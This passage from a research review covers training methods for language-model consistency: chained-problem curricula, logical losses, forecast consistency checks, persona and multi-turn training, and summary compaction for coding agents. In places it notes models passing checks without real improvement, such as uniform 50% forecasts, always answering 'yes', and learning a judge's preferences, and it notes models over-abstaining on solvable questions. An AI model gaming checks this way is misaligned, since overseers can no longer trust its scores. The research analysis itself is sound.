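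Motwani and colleagues therefore train in stages, first on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. Each stage makes success at the next length more common. In their simplified mathematical model, the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with chain length under direct training, but only in proportion to length under staged training.

The percentages of correct final answers show how this compares with other training that used the same amount of computation:

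| Problems in the chain | Before training | Trained on single problems | Trained on chains of five | Staged training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8 | 86.8 | 82.7 | 86.0 |
| 2 | 35.1 | 37.1 | 43.4 | 58.5 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 21.4 | 20.4 | 36.4 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 9.8 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |

Mixing all the lengths at random did worst, with 12.7% on chains of two.

These results also bear on whether failures are just small errors adding up. With 82.8% accuracy on single problems, independent errors would give 68.5% on chains of two, nearly double the actual figure. Motwani and colleagues conclude that chains require an additional skill, that of keeping track of intermediate values. They write the chance of still being correct after step $j$ as

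$$s_j = p \, \sigma_j \, s_{j-1}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy on a single problem and $\sigma_j$ is the reliability of carrying the state forward to step $j$. For chains of two, the figures imply a $\sigma_2$ of 0.51 before training and 0.79 after it. Part of this may be extra difficulty rather than lost state, since the chained version adds steps such as multiplying by ten and can put awkward numbers into an easy problem.

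Reinforcement learning sometimes only makes a model more likely to use a method it already had. To check for this, Motwani and colleagues gave the models up to 128 attempts at chains of six, seven and eight problems, and counted a chain as solved if any attempt was right. The staged model solved considerably more chains than the original, while ordinary reinforcement learning on single problems gave almost no lasting advantage. This suggests that staged training taught the model something new.

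Some of the skill transferred to other tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Test | Before training | Ordinary training on single problems | Staged training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition-style mathematics) | 64.2 | 66.2 | 69.2 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition mathematics) | 5.1 | 6.9 | 10.5 |
| Propositional logic | 22.9 | 12.4 | 47.1 |
| LongBench-v2 (questions about long texts) | 35.0 | 35.3 | 37.9 |
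| Hash-hop (following a shuffled chain of codes) | 16.0 | 14.8 | 18.7 |

The AIME score doubled, but only from about 1.5 correct answers to 3 out of 30. Gains on long texts were small, and scores fell slightly in geometry (3.7% to 2.6%) and in the Game of Life simulation (76.2% to 74.9%).

None of these tests involves writing prose. Applying the method to fiction would require stories in which a program can check a late fact against an early one. For example, a request could specify who gives the cellar key to whom in each chapter, and the reward could depend on whether the right person unlocks the door at the end. This reward would cover the key, but every detail the model invented would still need a checker.

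## Can a model be trained to obey logic across its statements?

In h1's chains of arithmetic problems, a wrong final answer shows that there was an error somewhere in the chain. Most prose has no final answer to check, but a reader can often tell that two statements conflict without knowing which one is wrong. Researchers have tried to use such conflicts to correct or train models, usually by asking a model many short questions separately and comparing the answers.

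Four rules come up most often. A statement and its negation can't both be true. If A implies B, a model that accepts A should also accept B. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, a property called transitivity, which Macaw violated when it denied that sparrows have feet. Rewording a question shouldn't change the answer. Larger models break these rules too. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025), Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not an organism.

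### Choosing answers that fit together

Early attempts to fix inconsistency changed how the model was trained, which made its answers more consistent but only slightly more accurate, if at all. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) instead left the model, Macaw, unchanged and corrected its answers afterwards. They stored its yes-or-no answers about 85 subjects, mostly animals and plants, along with its confidence in each answer. They also supplied 2,612 rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". A solver then searched for the set of answers with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for overruling an answer was larger when the model was more confident in it, and the penalty for breaking a rule was set by the rule's weight.

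For example, Macaw answered that a pine is a plant and also that it is a vertebrate, a combination that one rule excludes. The solver rejected "vertebrate" because Macaw had also answered that a pine is a tree, so rejecting "plant" would have broken other rules.

Kassner and colleagues measured consistency as how often the system accepts a rule's conclusion when it accepts the rule's condition. The solver raised consistency from 72.5% to 96.0% and accuracy, measured by F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), from 69.3 to 85.8. Macaw's mistakes were mostly false yeses, such as agreeing that a poodle is a bathroom, and rules that one category excludes another are good at catching those. But the solver also changed a correct answer, so that the system accepted that a rat is a cat. Rats have tails and catch mice, and several weak rules linking such traits to cats together outweighed the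 strong rule against it.

*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) replaces those hand-collected rules with a second model that estimates whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. In an illustration of the system, ConCoRD, the first model's top answer is Tbilisi for the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan. The second model detects the conflict, and the solver changes the Afghan answer to Kabul, the next candidate.

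With Macaw, ConCoRD raised F1 from 0.83 to 0.91 and consistency from 0.84 to 0.92. When Mitchell and colleagues gave the solver the hand-collected rules instead, the answers were slightly more consistent (0.93) but less accurate (F1 of 0.86).

Researchers are still developing such wrappers. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) presents one that makes a model's answers to a hypothesis and its negation logically consistent, without any training. But a solver adds computation to every query, and it can only reconcile answers in the same batch, so the same question may get a different answer in a later batch.

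### Turning a rule into a loss

Calanzone and colleagues trained the model to obey the rules without a solver. For each rule $\alpha$, they ask the model about every statement in it and read off $p_j$, the probability of a "yes" to statement $j$. They then add up the probabilities of all the combinations of true and false that satisfy the rule, and training minimises

$$L(\alpha) = -\ln \sum_{z \,\models\, \alpha} \;\prod_{j:\, z_j = \text{true}} p_j \prod_{j:\, z_j = \text{false}} (1 - p_j)$$

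Here $z$ is one combination, and $z \models \alpha$ means that it satisfies the rule.

Let A be "a daffodil is a flower" and B be "a daffodil is mortal", with the rule that A implies B. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.4. The rule is broken only if A is true and B is false. The formula treats the two answers as independent, so the probability of breaking the rule is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The rule therefore holds with probability 0.46, and the loss is −ln 0.46, or about 0.78.

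Training can lower this loss by making the model accept B, but also by making it deny A:

| | P(A) | P(B) | Loss for the rule alone | Loss for the rule plus "A is true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.78 | 1.02 |
| After accepting B | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| After denying A | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 3.91 |

A model that decides daffodils aren't flowers satisfies the rule perfectly well. Which way training goes depends on where the model starts. Write $a$ for P(A) and $b$ for P(B), so that the loss is $-\ln(1 - a(1-b))$. If we differentiate it with respect to the log-odds of each answer, the push down on A relative to the push up on B is

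$$\frac{1-a}{b}$$

In the example this is 0.1 / 0.4, so the first step pushes B up four times as hard as it pushes A down. But if the model starts unsure, with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.1$, the ratio is 5 and training mainly teaches it to deny A. (The same weights produce both answers, so a real update won't follow this ratio exactly.)

In *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, an earlier version of the work, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024) warned that the loss can harm accuracy for this reason. To address this, they add known facts to the rule. If A is known to be true, the only acceptable combination is that both are true, and the loss becomes very high when the model denies A, as the last column of the table shows.

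The remedy also makes the method less novel than it looks. The loss is now $-\ln(ab) = -\ln a - \ln b$, which is what ordinary fine-tuning on "A is true" and "B is true" would minimise, so here the rule only adds B as a training fact. The loss differs from ordinary fine-tuning when the known facts leave a question open. For example, the negation rule requires the model to accept either a statement or its negation without specifying which.

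### Gains on new subjects

Training used BeliefBank facts about seven subjects, including an albatross, a computer and a daffodil, and testing used the other 85. The only facts used to train models in this table were those that serve as the condition of some rule. Training with the logical loss also used the rules themselves.

| Macaw, 770 million parameters | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.81 | 0.83 |
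| With ConCoRD's solver | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the facts | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Logical loss | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Ordinary fine-tuning failed because about 90% of the statements are false, and the model learned to answer "false" to nearly everything. When trained on 75% of all the facts, including the conclusions of rules, the ordinarily fine-tuned model reached 0.97 and 0.98, about the same as the logical loss with those facts (0.95 and 0.98). So the rules helped most when labelled facts were scarce.

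The test also favours a model that has learned the rules, because answers that agree with the rules count as correct. Kassner and colleagues labelled a few facts about each subject by hand and derived the rest by applying the rules. Calanzone and colleagues give the example "if an albatross is a bird, it can fly" and hope that the model will extend the pattern to other birds, but the 85 test subjects include penguins, which can't fly.

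They then trained Llama 2 7B on different rules. The columns other than F1 and perplexity give the share of rules that the model's own answers obey, averaged over four ways of asking. "Reverse" is the rule that if B is false, A is false too. Perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text, and lower is better.

| Llama 2 7B | F1 | Negation | Implication | Reverse | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
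| Untrained | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 52.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 116.9 |
| Negation rule only | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 62.2 |
| Implication rule only | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 67.2 |
| Both rules | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 62.2 |

Learning one rule didn't reliably teach the others. The model trained on implication gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 99% of the time. How often the model trained on negation obeyed that rule depended on the words it had to answer with. It obeyed 92% of the time with "true" or "false", always with "yes" or "no", 1% of the time with "correct" or "incorrect", and never with "right" or "wrong". Training on both rules together worked much better, with negation scores between 0.76 and 0.91 whichever words the model used.

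Calanzone and colleagues conclude that their training doesn't harm fluency. That is true compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but perplexity still rose 19% over the untrained model. For Llama 3.1 8B, they report a perplexity of exactly 78.22 both before and after training, which would be a surprising coincidence if the model's weights had changed.

Some of the gains extended to other data. After Llama 2 7B was trained on rules about six broad categories, such as dogs and boats, its F1 on 432 narrower kinds rose from 0.21 to 0.72, but its score on the reverse rule fell from 0.84 to 0.59.

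The result on unseen, longer chains of reasoning is harder to interpret. In one such chain, melting is a phase change and phase changes don't alter mass, so melting doesn't change the mass of ice. The untrained model's consistency fell from 87% to 63% as the chains grew deeper, while the model trained on implication stayed at 98%. But every statement in the test is true, and a model that always answers "yes" can't violate an implication. When it had to answer "yes" or "no", the model trained on implication answered "yes" 2,557 times, never answered "no", and gave 78 invalid answers. The model trained on both rules sometimes answered "no", and its consistency was about 69% at every depth.

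### Agreement as a reward

The logical loss needs a list of rules and a probability for each short answer. Agreement between whole answers is easier to obtain, and several recent projects use it as a training signal.

The simplest version of this training treats a model's most common answer as correct. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model attempted each mathematics problem several times and then trained on the solutions whose answer matched a target. Its score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 1.5 points when the target was its own majority answer, 4.5 points when it was the consensus of other models, and 5.5 points when it was the true answer. Each figure comes from one training run, so the order of the gains is more informative than their sizes. If a model usually makes the same mistake, training on its majority answer reinforces that mistake, which other models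 are less likely to share.

Another approach compares the reasoning with the answer. In *CLARity* (2025), a small second model reads the reasoning behind a multiple-choice answer and identifies the options it supports. If these don't match the option chosen, the model being trained gets a penalty. *CORA* (2026) applies a similar reward to models that also process images, and reports a larger benefit on visual puzzles, which depend more on intermediate reasoning, than on its other task. *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (2025) instead samples several answers from one line of reasoning and gives a higher reward when there are fewer different answers. It also rewards correct answers, which is sensible because a model could be perfectly consistent by always choosing option C.

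The work closest to formal logic concerns models that judge whether a text meets a set of rules. Such a judge contradicts itself if, for example, it passes a text on the whole set but fails it on one rule. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning worked poorly because the models were so inconsistent that collecting enough consistent examples took too much computation. The judges were instead trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded overall verdicts that fit the original model's verdicts on the separate rules. A second term in the training discourages the model from changing those separate verdicts. Without it, the judge might become consistent by changing them to fit its overall verdict, much as a model can satisfy "if A then B" by denying A. The weakness is that an error in the original verdict on a single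 rule becomes part of the standard for the overall one.

### Forecasts that have to add up

Consistency checks are especially useful for forecasts, because nobody can grade them yet. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models for the probabilities of related events, one question at a time, and checked the answers against ten rules. For instance, the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1, and P(A) × P(B given A) must equal P(A and B).

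They measure a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the presidency, a trader can bet against both and come out ahead whoever wins. For an event with forecast $p$ and its negation with forecast $q$, the measure is

$$V = -2 \ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

It is zero when $q = 1 - p$. Forecasts of 50% and 60%, which add up to 110%, give about 0.01, and Paleka and colleagues count that or anything higher as a failure.

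By this standard o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, failed on 58% of negation pairs and 56% of reworded pairs on questions from forecasting websites. It failed on only 27% of implication pairs, but that rule is easier to satisfy because it only requires P(A) to be no higher than P(B).

More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate, but the strength of the correlation varied a great deal. For negation, it was positive on one set of questions and negative on the other. Stronger models also tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so making a given model more consistent won't necessarily make it more accurate.

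Paleka and colleagues tested this with a wrapper around GPT-4o mini that asks related questions and adjusts the forecasts to fit together. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules the wrapper used, but did not reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate. The wrapper can fall short even on its own rule. If three wordings of a question get 50%, 60% and 70%, averaging each neighbouring pair gives 55% and 65%, which are still 10 points apart. Paleka and colleagues suggest training models on such checks but warn that a model could learn to pass them without forecasting any better. For example, answering 50% to every question satisfies the negation and rewording rules.

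*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that a different kind of adjustment improves both consistency and accuracy. Suppose a system separately forecasts whether a candidate will win by at least 1% of the vote and by at least 5%, and gives the second a higher probability. The method reconciles the two forecasts using the reasoning behind each as well as the numbers. This may help because the reasoning can show which forecast is better supported. But the method is applied after forecasting, so its gains don't show that training would achieve the same.

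Newer models may need less correction. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested did extremely well on two checks, one for mutually exclusive outcomes and one for chains of implications. However, it compares the probabilities a model gives to different outcomes of the same event, whereas Paleka and colleagues asked every question separately, so the results aren't directly comparable.

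### From short answers to a long text

A developer would have to turn a story into statements and rules before applying a logical loss to it. BeliefBank's statements are short and don't depend on time, but each statement from a story would need a time attached. The rules would also have to specify what changes when Anna gives the cellar key to Ben. A program that extracted the statements and rules from the text would make mistakes, and training would then reward the model for obeying false rules. Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that incorrect rules can damage both consistency and fluency.

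Checking many statements together also takes a lot of computation. Twenty statements have about a million combinations of true and false, and 200 have about $10^{60}$. Calanzone and colleagues avoid listing them by compiling each rule into a compact circuit that reuses shared parts of the calculation. This takes 2.5 milliseconds for the rules in BeliefBank, which are small. In general the problem is #P-hard, meaning no known method is fast for every set of rules. Checking only small rules is fast, but it would miss a contradiction like the one about ten guests in nine bedrooms unless a further rule connected all the statements.

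None of these studies measured whether consistency across short answers carries over to a long text. Calanzone and colleagues limited Llama's answers to four tokens. There is also reason to expect only partial transfer, because their training changes what the model's weights encode about birds and flowers, while a story's invented facts are only in its context window. For example, a model that has learned that everything mortal dies could still write Ben as alive after he drowned in chapter 4.

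Training with a logical loss might help more with contradictions that depend on common knowledge, such as an armless character who waves, because the unstated premise that waving requires an arm comes from the model's weights. Researchers could test this by having the same model write long stories before and after the training, then comparing how often the stories contradict facts stated in the text with how often they contradict unstated common knowledge.

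## Can training keep a model coherent over long interactions and beyond its context window?

The logical training methods work on short, separate answers. In a conversation, a model also has to stay consistent with what it read or wrote a few messages ago. Reinforcement learning can train for this directly by having the model hold whole conversations and scoring either every reply or only the last one. Developers have extended the method to tasks too long for the context window, where the model has to continue from its own summary.

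### Rewarding a stable persona

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play three kinds of people: a patient in therapy, a student with a preferred way of learning, and someone making small talk. Researchers use simulated users like these to train and test tutoring or counselling software. Models without this training often play the roles badly, and a "depressed" patient, for example, may become cheerful after a single turn.

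A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, acts as the judge. It reads the persona $P$ and one line of dialogue $r_t$, and decides whether the line fits. The score for a conversation of $T$ lines is the share that fit:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

Here $J$ is 1 if the line fits the persona and 0 if it doesn't. Abdulhai and colleagues used these verdicts as rewards to train Llama 3.1 8B. Its score rose by 58.5% in small talk, 37.6% for patients and 20.6% for students, more than with supervised fine-tuning. In an earlier comparison, the untrained model scored 0.62, 0.66 and 0.82, so the trained model probably reached 0.90 or more on all three.

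The same judge supplied the reward and the test score, so some of the gain may come from learning what the judge scores highly. Human raters agreed with the judge about persona between 75% and 90% of the time, depending on the task, and people also favoured the trained model in an evaluation of ten conversations.

The judge can miss contradictions with the persona because it is given each line without the rest of the conversation. In one printed conversation, the model was playing Ethan, who grew up in Wisconsin and works for a brewery. The model introduced him as a search-and-rescue worker from the Pacific Northwest, then told a story about rescuing a hiker. The judge flagged both lines. But it passed a later line about his five years at the rescue organisation, which was the same invented job, because the line suited someone who cares about conservation.

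Ethan's story is wrong but consistent with itself, which seems to be common. In small talk, the untrained Llama 8B scored 0.99 for not contradicting its own earlier lines, compared with 0.62 for fitting the persona.

Rewarding every line for fitting a fixed description can also discourage reasonable changes in a character. A real patient may feel better after forty lines of good advice, and Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward could penalise such a change. A model trained this way to play a sour lighthouse keeper would keep him sour, even in a story about how he came to like his neighbours.

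### When instructions arrive in pieces

The models that Laban and colleagues tested had nearly the opposite problem. They guessed before the user had finished explaining, then stuck to the guess. Rewarding only correct answers doesn't encourage a model to wait, so *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds a reward for declining to answer.

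In most of the training conversations, the user supplies a whole maths or programming problem, one piece per turn, and the model earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is right. In about a tenth, the conversation stops before the last piece, and the model earns 1 for abstaining. Training starts with complete problems in one message. Each time the average reward reaches 80% of its initial level on complete problems, the number of pieces increases by one, up to five.

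For Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, the scores out of 100 changed as follows:

| Task | All pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 88.4 → 87.2 | 72.8 → 82.2 |
| Python functions | 60.0 → 63.2 | 35.0 → 44.8 |
| Database queries | 76.0 → 77.6 | 46.1 → 63.2 |
| Calls to other software | 99.0 → 97.4 | 48.5 → 52.3 |

After training, the model kept 75.1% of its one-message score on average, up from 62.6%. The one-message scores barely changed, so it mostly got better at handling the conversation rather than at the tasks. The largest gain was on database queries, which weren't part of the training.

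Fine-tuning the same model on Gemini 2.5 Pro's output left the figure at 62.7%. However, Gemini itself keeps only 56.6% of its score when instructions arrive in pieces, so it was a poor teacher, and imitating a better one might work.

Some practice at abstaining helped the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, but too much made it decline to answer questions it could have solved. The model kept 64.3% of its one-message score when it never practised abstaining, 71.9% when a tenth of its training conversations called for it, and 27.4% when half of them did.

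It is also hard to decide when a model *should* abstain. In the example of Jay and his snowballs, if the conversation stops just before the user mentions melting, the model knows that Jay makes 20 an hour and wants 60. Three hours is a sensible answer, but this reward would count it as a failure because information is missing, even though the model has no way of knowing that.

Abstaining doesn't help when the user gives a complete request and then corrects it. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this case as well as instructions given in pieces. The researchers had GPT-4o trace wrong final answers to their source, using only problems that the models usually solved when given all the information at once. GPT-4o attributed roughly 70–90% of the failures to earlier replies, and the rest to new mistakes in the last turn. The final answer was also about as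 similar to the previous reply in failed conversations as in successful ones, so the models seemed to reuse their earlier reasoning whether or not it was sound.

Their remedy uses the model's own behaviour in the easier setting as a guide. They select conversations in which the model does worse than it would with the whole request $q$ in one message. They then reward the last reply $m$, which has $n$ tokens, for being correct and also for having a high value of

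$$R_s = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_{\text{ref}}(m_t \mid q, m_1, \ldots, m_{t-1})\right)^{1/n}$$

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, would give the reply's tokens if it had read everything at once. A reply working out that Jay gains 12 snowballs an hour would score well, while "three hours, as before" would score badly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues report that the method beats standard fine-tuning, carries over from maths to code, and works even without a program to check the answers.

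The reward is higher for replies that the model might have written without its earlier ones. This suits arithmetic but not a novel, where chapter 5 has to fit the chapter 4 already written. Training a model to disregard its earlier work conflicts with training it to keep a persona, and a writer needs to know when to do each.

Another option is to train a model to keep a short rolling memory instead of the whole conversation, as Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) did in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*. They trained it only on arithmetic problems given in pieces, but report gains on harder maths and on questions about long texts. The trained models also did better than full-history models when both could read the full history, so practice at deciding what to keep may help a model read a conversation as well as shorten it.

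### Training the summaries along with the work

The conversations above would have fit in the context window, but a coding agent that has read dozens of files may run out of room and have to replace its history with a summary or stop. Developers usually specify in a prompt what the summary should include, without training the model on how useful the summary turns out to be.

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, made the summary part of the training. The paper came out in July 2026, and three of its authors had been interns at Z.AI, the company behind the open GLM models they trained. For GLM-4.5-Air, which worked with a context of 80,000 tokens, a training run goes like this:

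1. The agent works on a programming task, reading files, editing them and running tests.
2. When fewer than 10,240 tokens of space remain, the program adds an instruction to summarise the earlier work, including the user's requests, the errors so far and what remains to be done.
3. The model writes the summary.
4. The program rebuilds the context from the system's instructions, the summary and the last two turns in full.
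5. The agent continues from there, and the program can repeat the process up to three times.
6. At the end, the program checks the solution. The resulting reward applies to everything the model wrote, including the summaries.

Leaving an important file path out of a summary can cause the task to fail, which lowers the summary's reward. Summaries are not scored separately on how good they look.

To find out how much summaries matter, the researchers kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. With its own summaries, the agent solved 50.5% of the tasks they used from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. It solved 49.0% with summaries from Qwen3-30B-A3B and 55.5% with summaries from Qwen3.5-27B, so its own summaries had room to improve. But the instruction for writing summaries also asks for next steps, and a stronger model might work out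 how to fix the bug while writing them, so some of the difference could be help with the task rather than better memory.

### Giving an early summary the right amount of credit

If a task succeeds after 40,000 tokens, the training method has to estimate how much each token contributed. CompactionRL uses a second network, called a critic, which reads the context at each point and predicts the final reward. If the prediction jumps after the agent opens a certain file, opening it was probably a good move. Let $\delta_t$ be the change at token $t$, with the actual reward entering at the last token. The token's credit, or advantage, is the sum of the changes from that point on, with later ones counting for less:

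$$A_t = \sum_{\ell \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^{\ell}\, \delta_{t+\ell}$$

The factor $\gamma\lambda$ is slightly below 1.

Compaction divides the run into segments, and the software trains on each one separately, with the final reward at the end of each. A summary written early in the task would then get credit as if the agent had finished the job immediately afterwards. CompactionRL corrects for this by multiplying the advantages in segment $s$ by

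$$(\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}}$$

where $N_{>s}$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in all later segments. If $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.9999 and the model wrote another 10,000 tokens after the summary, the factor is 0.37. The summary still gets credit for the success, but a little over a third as much.

Li, Hou and colleagues describe this correction as an approximation. An exact calculation would be slower because it would pass the critic's later predictions back to the earlier segments. The correction shrinks the credit for an action's immediate effects, which an exact calculation wouldn't do.

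CompactionRL averages the training loss over tokens rather than segments, a simpler choice that mattered more than its discount for later segments. A summary is much shorter than the stretch of work before it, so averaging over segments would give each summary token far more weight than each token of work. It would also give runs with many compactions more weight than runs with few. GLM-4.5-Air scored 59.8% on the SWE-bench tasks before this training and 66.4% after training with the full method. It scored 63.0% when trained without the discount and 60.0% when trained without token averaging, almost no better than before.

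### Better summaries or better programmers?

The training could have raised scores just by making the agent better at programming. The next table helps separate the two effects. All scores are percentages of tasks solved with compaction on. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, an agent carries out tasks by typing commands.

| Training | GLM-4.5-Air, SWE-bench | GLM-4.5-Air, Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7-Flash, SWE-bench | GLM-4.7-Flash, Terminal-Bench |
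|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 59.8 | 21.3 | 50.5 | 13.5 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, no compaction | 62.5 | 23.6 | 48.2 | 12.4 |
| With compaction, but no training on the summaries | 64.5 | 21.7 | 54.5 | 12.4 |
| CompactionRL | 66.4 | 26.2 | 56.0 | 20.2 |

GLM-4.5-Air gained 6.6 points on SWE-bench and 4.9 on Terminal-Bench. Of the SWE-bench gain, 2.7 points came from ordinary programming practice, 2.0 from practice at continuing from summaries, and 1.9 from training on the summaries themselves. On Terminal-Bench, nearly all of the gain came with the last step.

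Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash's SWE-bench score from 47.3% to 52.5% without compaction, but lowered it from 50.5% to 48.2% with compaction. So training that improved the model's programming within one context window didn't improve its ability to continue from a summary.

These steps are small compared with the noise. The SWE-bench results use 200 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so 2 points is four tasks, and the standard deviation over three test runs was as high as 2.4 points. OpenAI also reported in February 2026 that models had seen some of the benchmark's tasks in training, and that many of the hard tasks it audited had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September. Every row of the table uses the same tasks, so these faults don't explain the differences between rows, but they leave fewer tasks on which a better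 agent can score higher.

The agent uses the same weights to write summaries and to program, so training on the summaries might also change how it programs. A cleaner test would be to swap the summaries, giving the trained model's to the untrained agent and vice versa.

There is some direct evidence that the summaries improved. Li, Hou and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 grade summaries from 79 tasks on a scale from 0 to 5. Summaries by the model trained with CompactionRL averaged 3.52, compared with 3.30 for the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The plausible range for the difference was 0.02 to 0.42. The largest gain was in preserving the user's requirements, from 3.67 to 4.00. One of the worse summaries described a database failure as current, although a later test had passed. The agent kept trying to fix a problem that no longer existed and failed the task. This is the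 same kind of mistake as writing that Anna still has the cellar key after she has given it to Ben.

The trained skill also depends heavily on the loop. With compaction off, the trained GLM-4.5-Air solved 59.1% of the SWE-bench tasks, only slightly more than the 57.8% it solved before training. Even with a 160,000-token window and no compaction, it solved 61.8%, while a model trained with the longer window solved 64.0%. With compaction on, the CompactionRL model did better, at 66.4% to 62.8%. This is a good example of reading (b), a trained skill inside a simple loop, because the model learned to work well with summaries and lost most of the benefit without them.

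### A separate signal for each summary

A single reward at the end is a crude measure of a summary's quality. An excellent summary gets a low reward if the agent makes a mistake 20,000 tokens later, and a bad one gets a high reward if the agent happens to rediscover what was missing. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) adds a signal tied more directly to each summary, based on the idea that an agent should behave after compaction as it would have with its full history.

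Suppose a user told an agent early on to leave `payments.py` alone, but the summary omits this and the agent starts to edit the file. The training program still has access to the full history, so it can compute the probability of that action with the summary alone and again with the full history. The model might assign the edit a probability of 0.5 given only the summary and 0.01 given the full history. ln(0.5/0.01) is about 3.9, a large difference in behaviour.

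RECAP does this for every token the agent writes until the next compaction. Write $\tilde{h}$ for the compacted context, $h$ for the original one, and $s_j$ for what has happened since the compaction, up to token $j$. The distortion $D$ is the expected value of

$$\sum_{j} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{h}, s_j)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid h, s_j)\big)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when they are identical.

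This produces two training signals. The summary gets a higher reward when the distortion is low, and each later token gets a score of

$$\ln \frac{\pi(a_j \mid h, s_j)}{\pi(a_j \mid \tilde{h}, s_j)}$$

where $a_j$ is the token itself. For the edit to `payments.py` this is −3.9, so training makes the edit less likely. The second signal is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own predictions under better conditions. (*MAIGO* (2026) applies self-distillation to instructions that arrive in pieces.) A weight sets how much both signals count relative to success at the task.

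For coherence, this approach has the advantage that it can penalise the agent for forgetting a rule that no test checks. If the software still works after the forbidden edit, CompactionRL rewards the whole run, but RECAP can still detect that the agent would have behaved differently if it had remembered the instruction.

But RECAP uses the full history as the standard, and a long history can itself mislead a model. If the agent would have kept repeating a failed search because its context was full of failed searches, a summary that stopped the repetition would count as a distortion, and the reward for finishing the task has to outweigh this. Losses can also carry over from one summary to the next. At the second compaction, the "original" history begins with the first summary, so any rule the first summary dropped is missing from the standard too.

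Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with thinking switched off. They compared RECAP with GRPO, the group-based reinforcement learning method, using the final task reward alone. BrowseComp-Plus tests search over a fixed collection of documents. The scores are percentages.

| Training and context | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 32,000 tokens with compaction | 40.7 | 45.8 |
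| Task reward only, 32,000 tokens with compaction | 58.2 | 46.8 |
| RECAP, 32,000 tokens with compaction | 62.8 | 51.1 |
| Task reward only, 128,000 tokens without compaction | 63.8 | 55.5 |

RECAP raised scores by 4.6 points on the search questions and 4.3 on the software tasks, and its agents used fewer tool calls. On the search questions, it scored within a point of a model with a context window four times as large. Its accuracy was still 60% or more when the window was reduced to 16,000 tokens and the agent had to summarise more often.

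The software result, which uses all 500 tasks, depends on how much weight the extra signals get. RECAP scored 51.1% and 49.8% with two of the four weights tried, but 46.3% and 46.5% with the other two, slightly below the 46.8% for the task reward alone. The researchers properly chose the best weight on a separate set of 100 problems, but it led by only one problem there. The search result uses only 150 questions and varied more from run to run.

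Neither signal did much by itself. Rewarding only the summaries lowered the search score from 58.2% to 56.7%, and training only the later actions raised it to 60.3%. On the software tasks, each signal alone added about a point or less, but the two together added 4.3 points. As with CompactionRL, a model seems to need to learn to use summaries as well as write them. Nobody has yet compared the two methods on the same model, so it is unclear which is better.

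### What companies say about their own models

In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max, a coding model it described as its first "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows" through compaction. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) states that the model can work coherently over millions of tokens and that OpenAI had seen it work on a single task for more than 24 hours.

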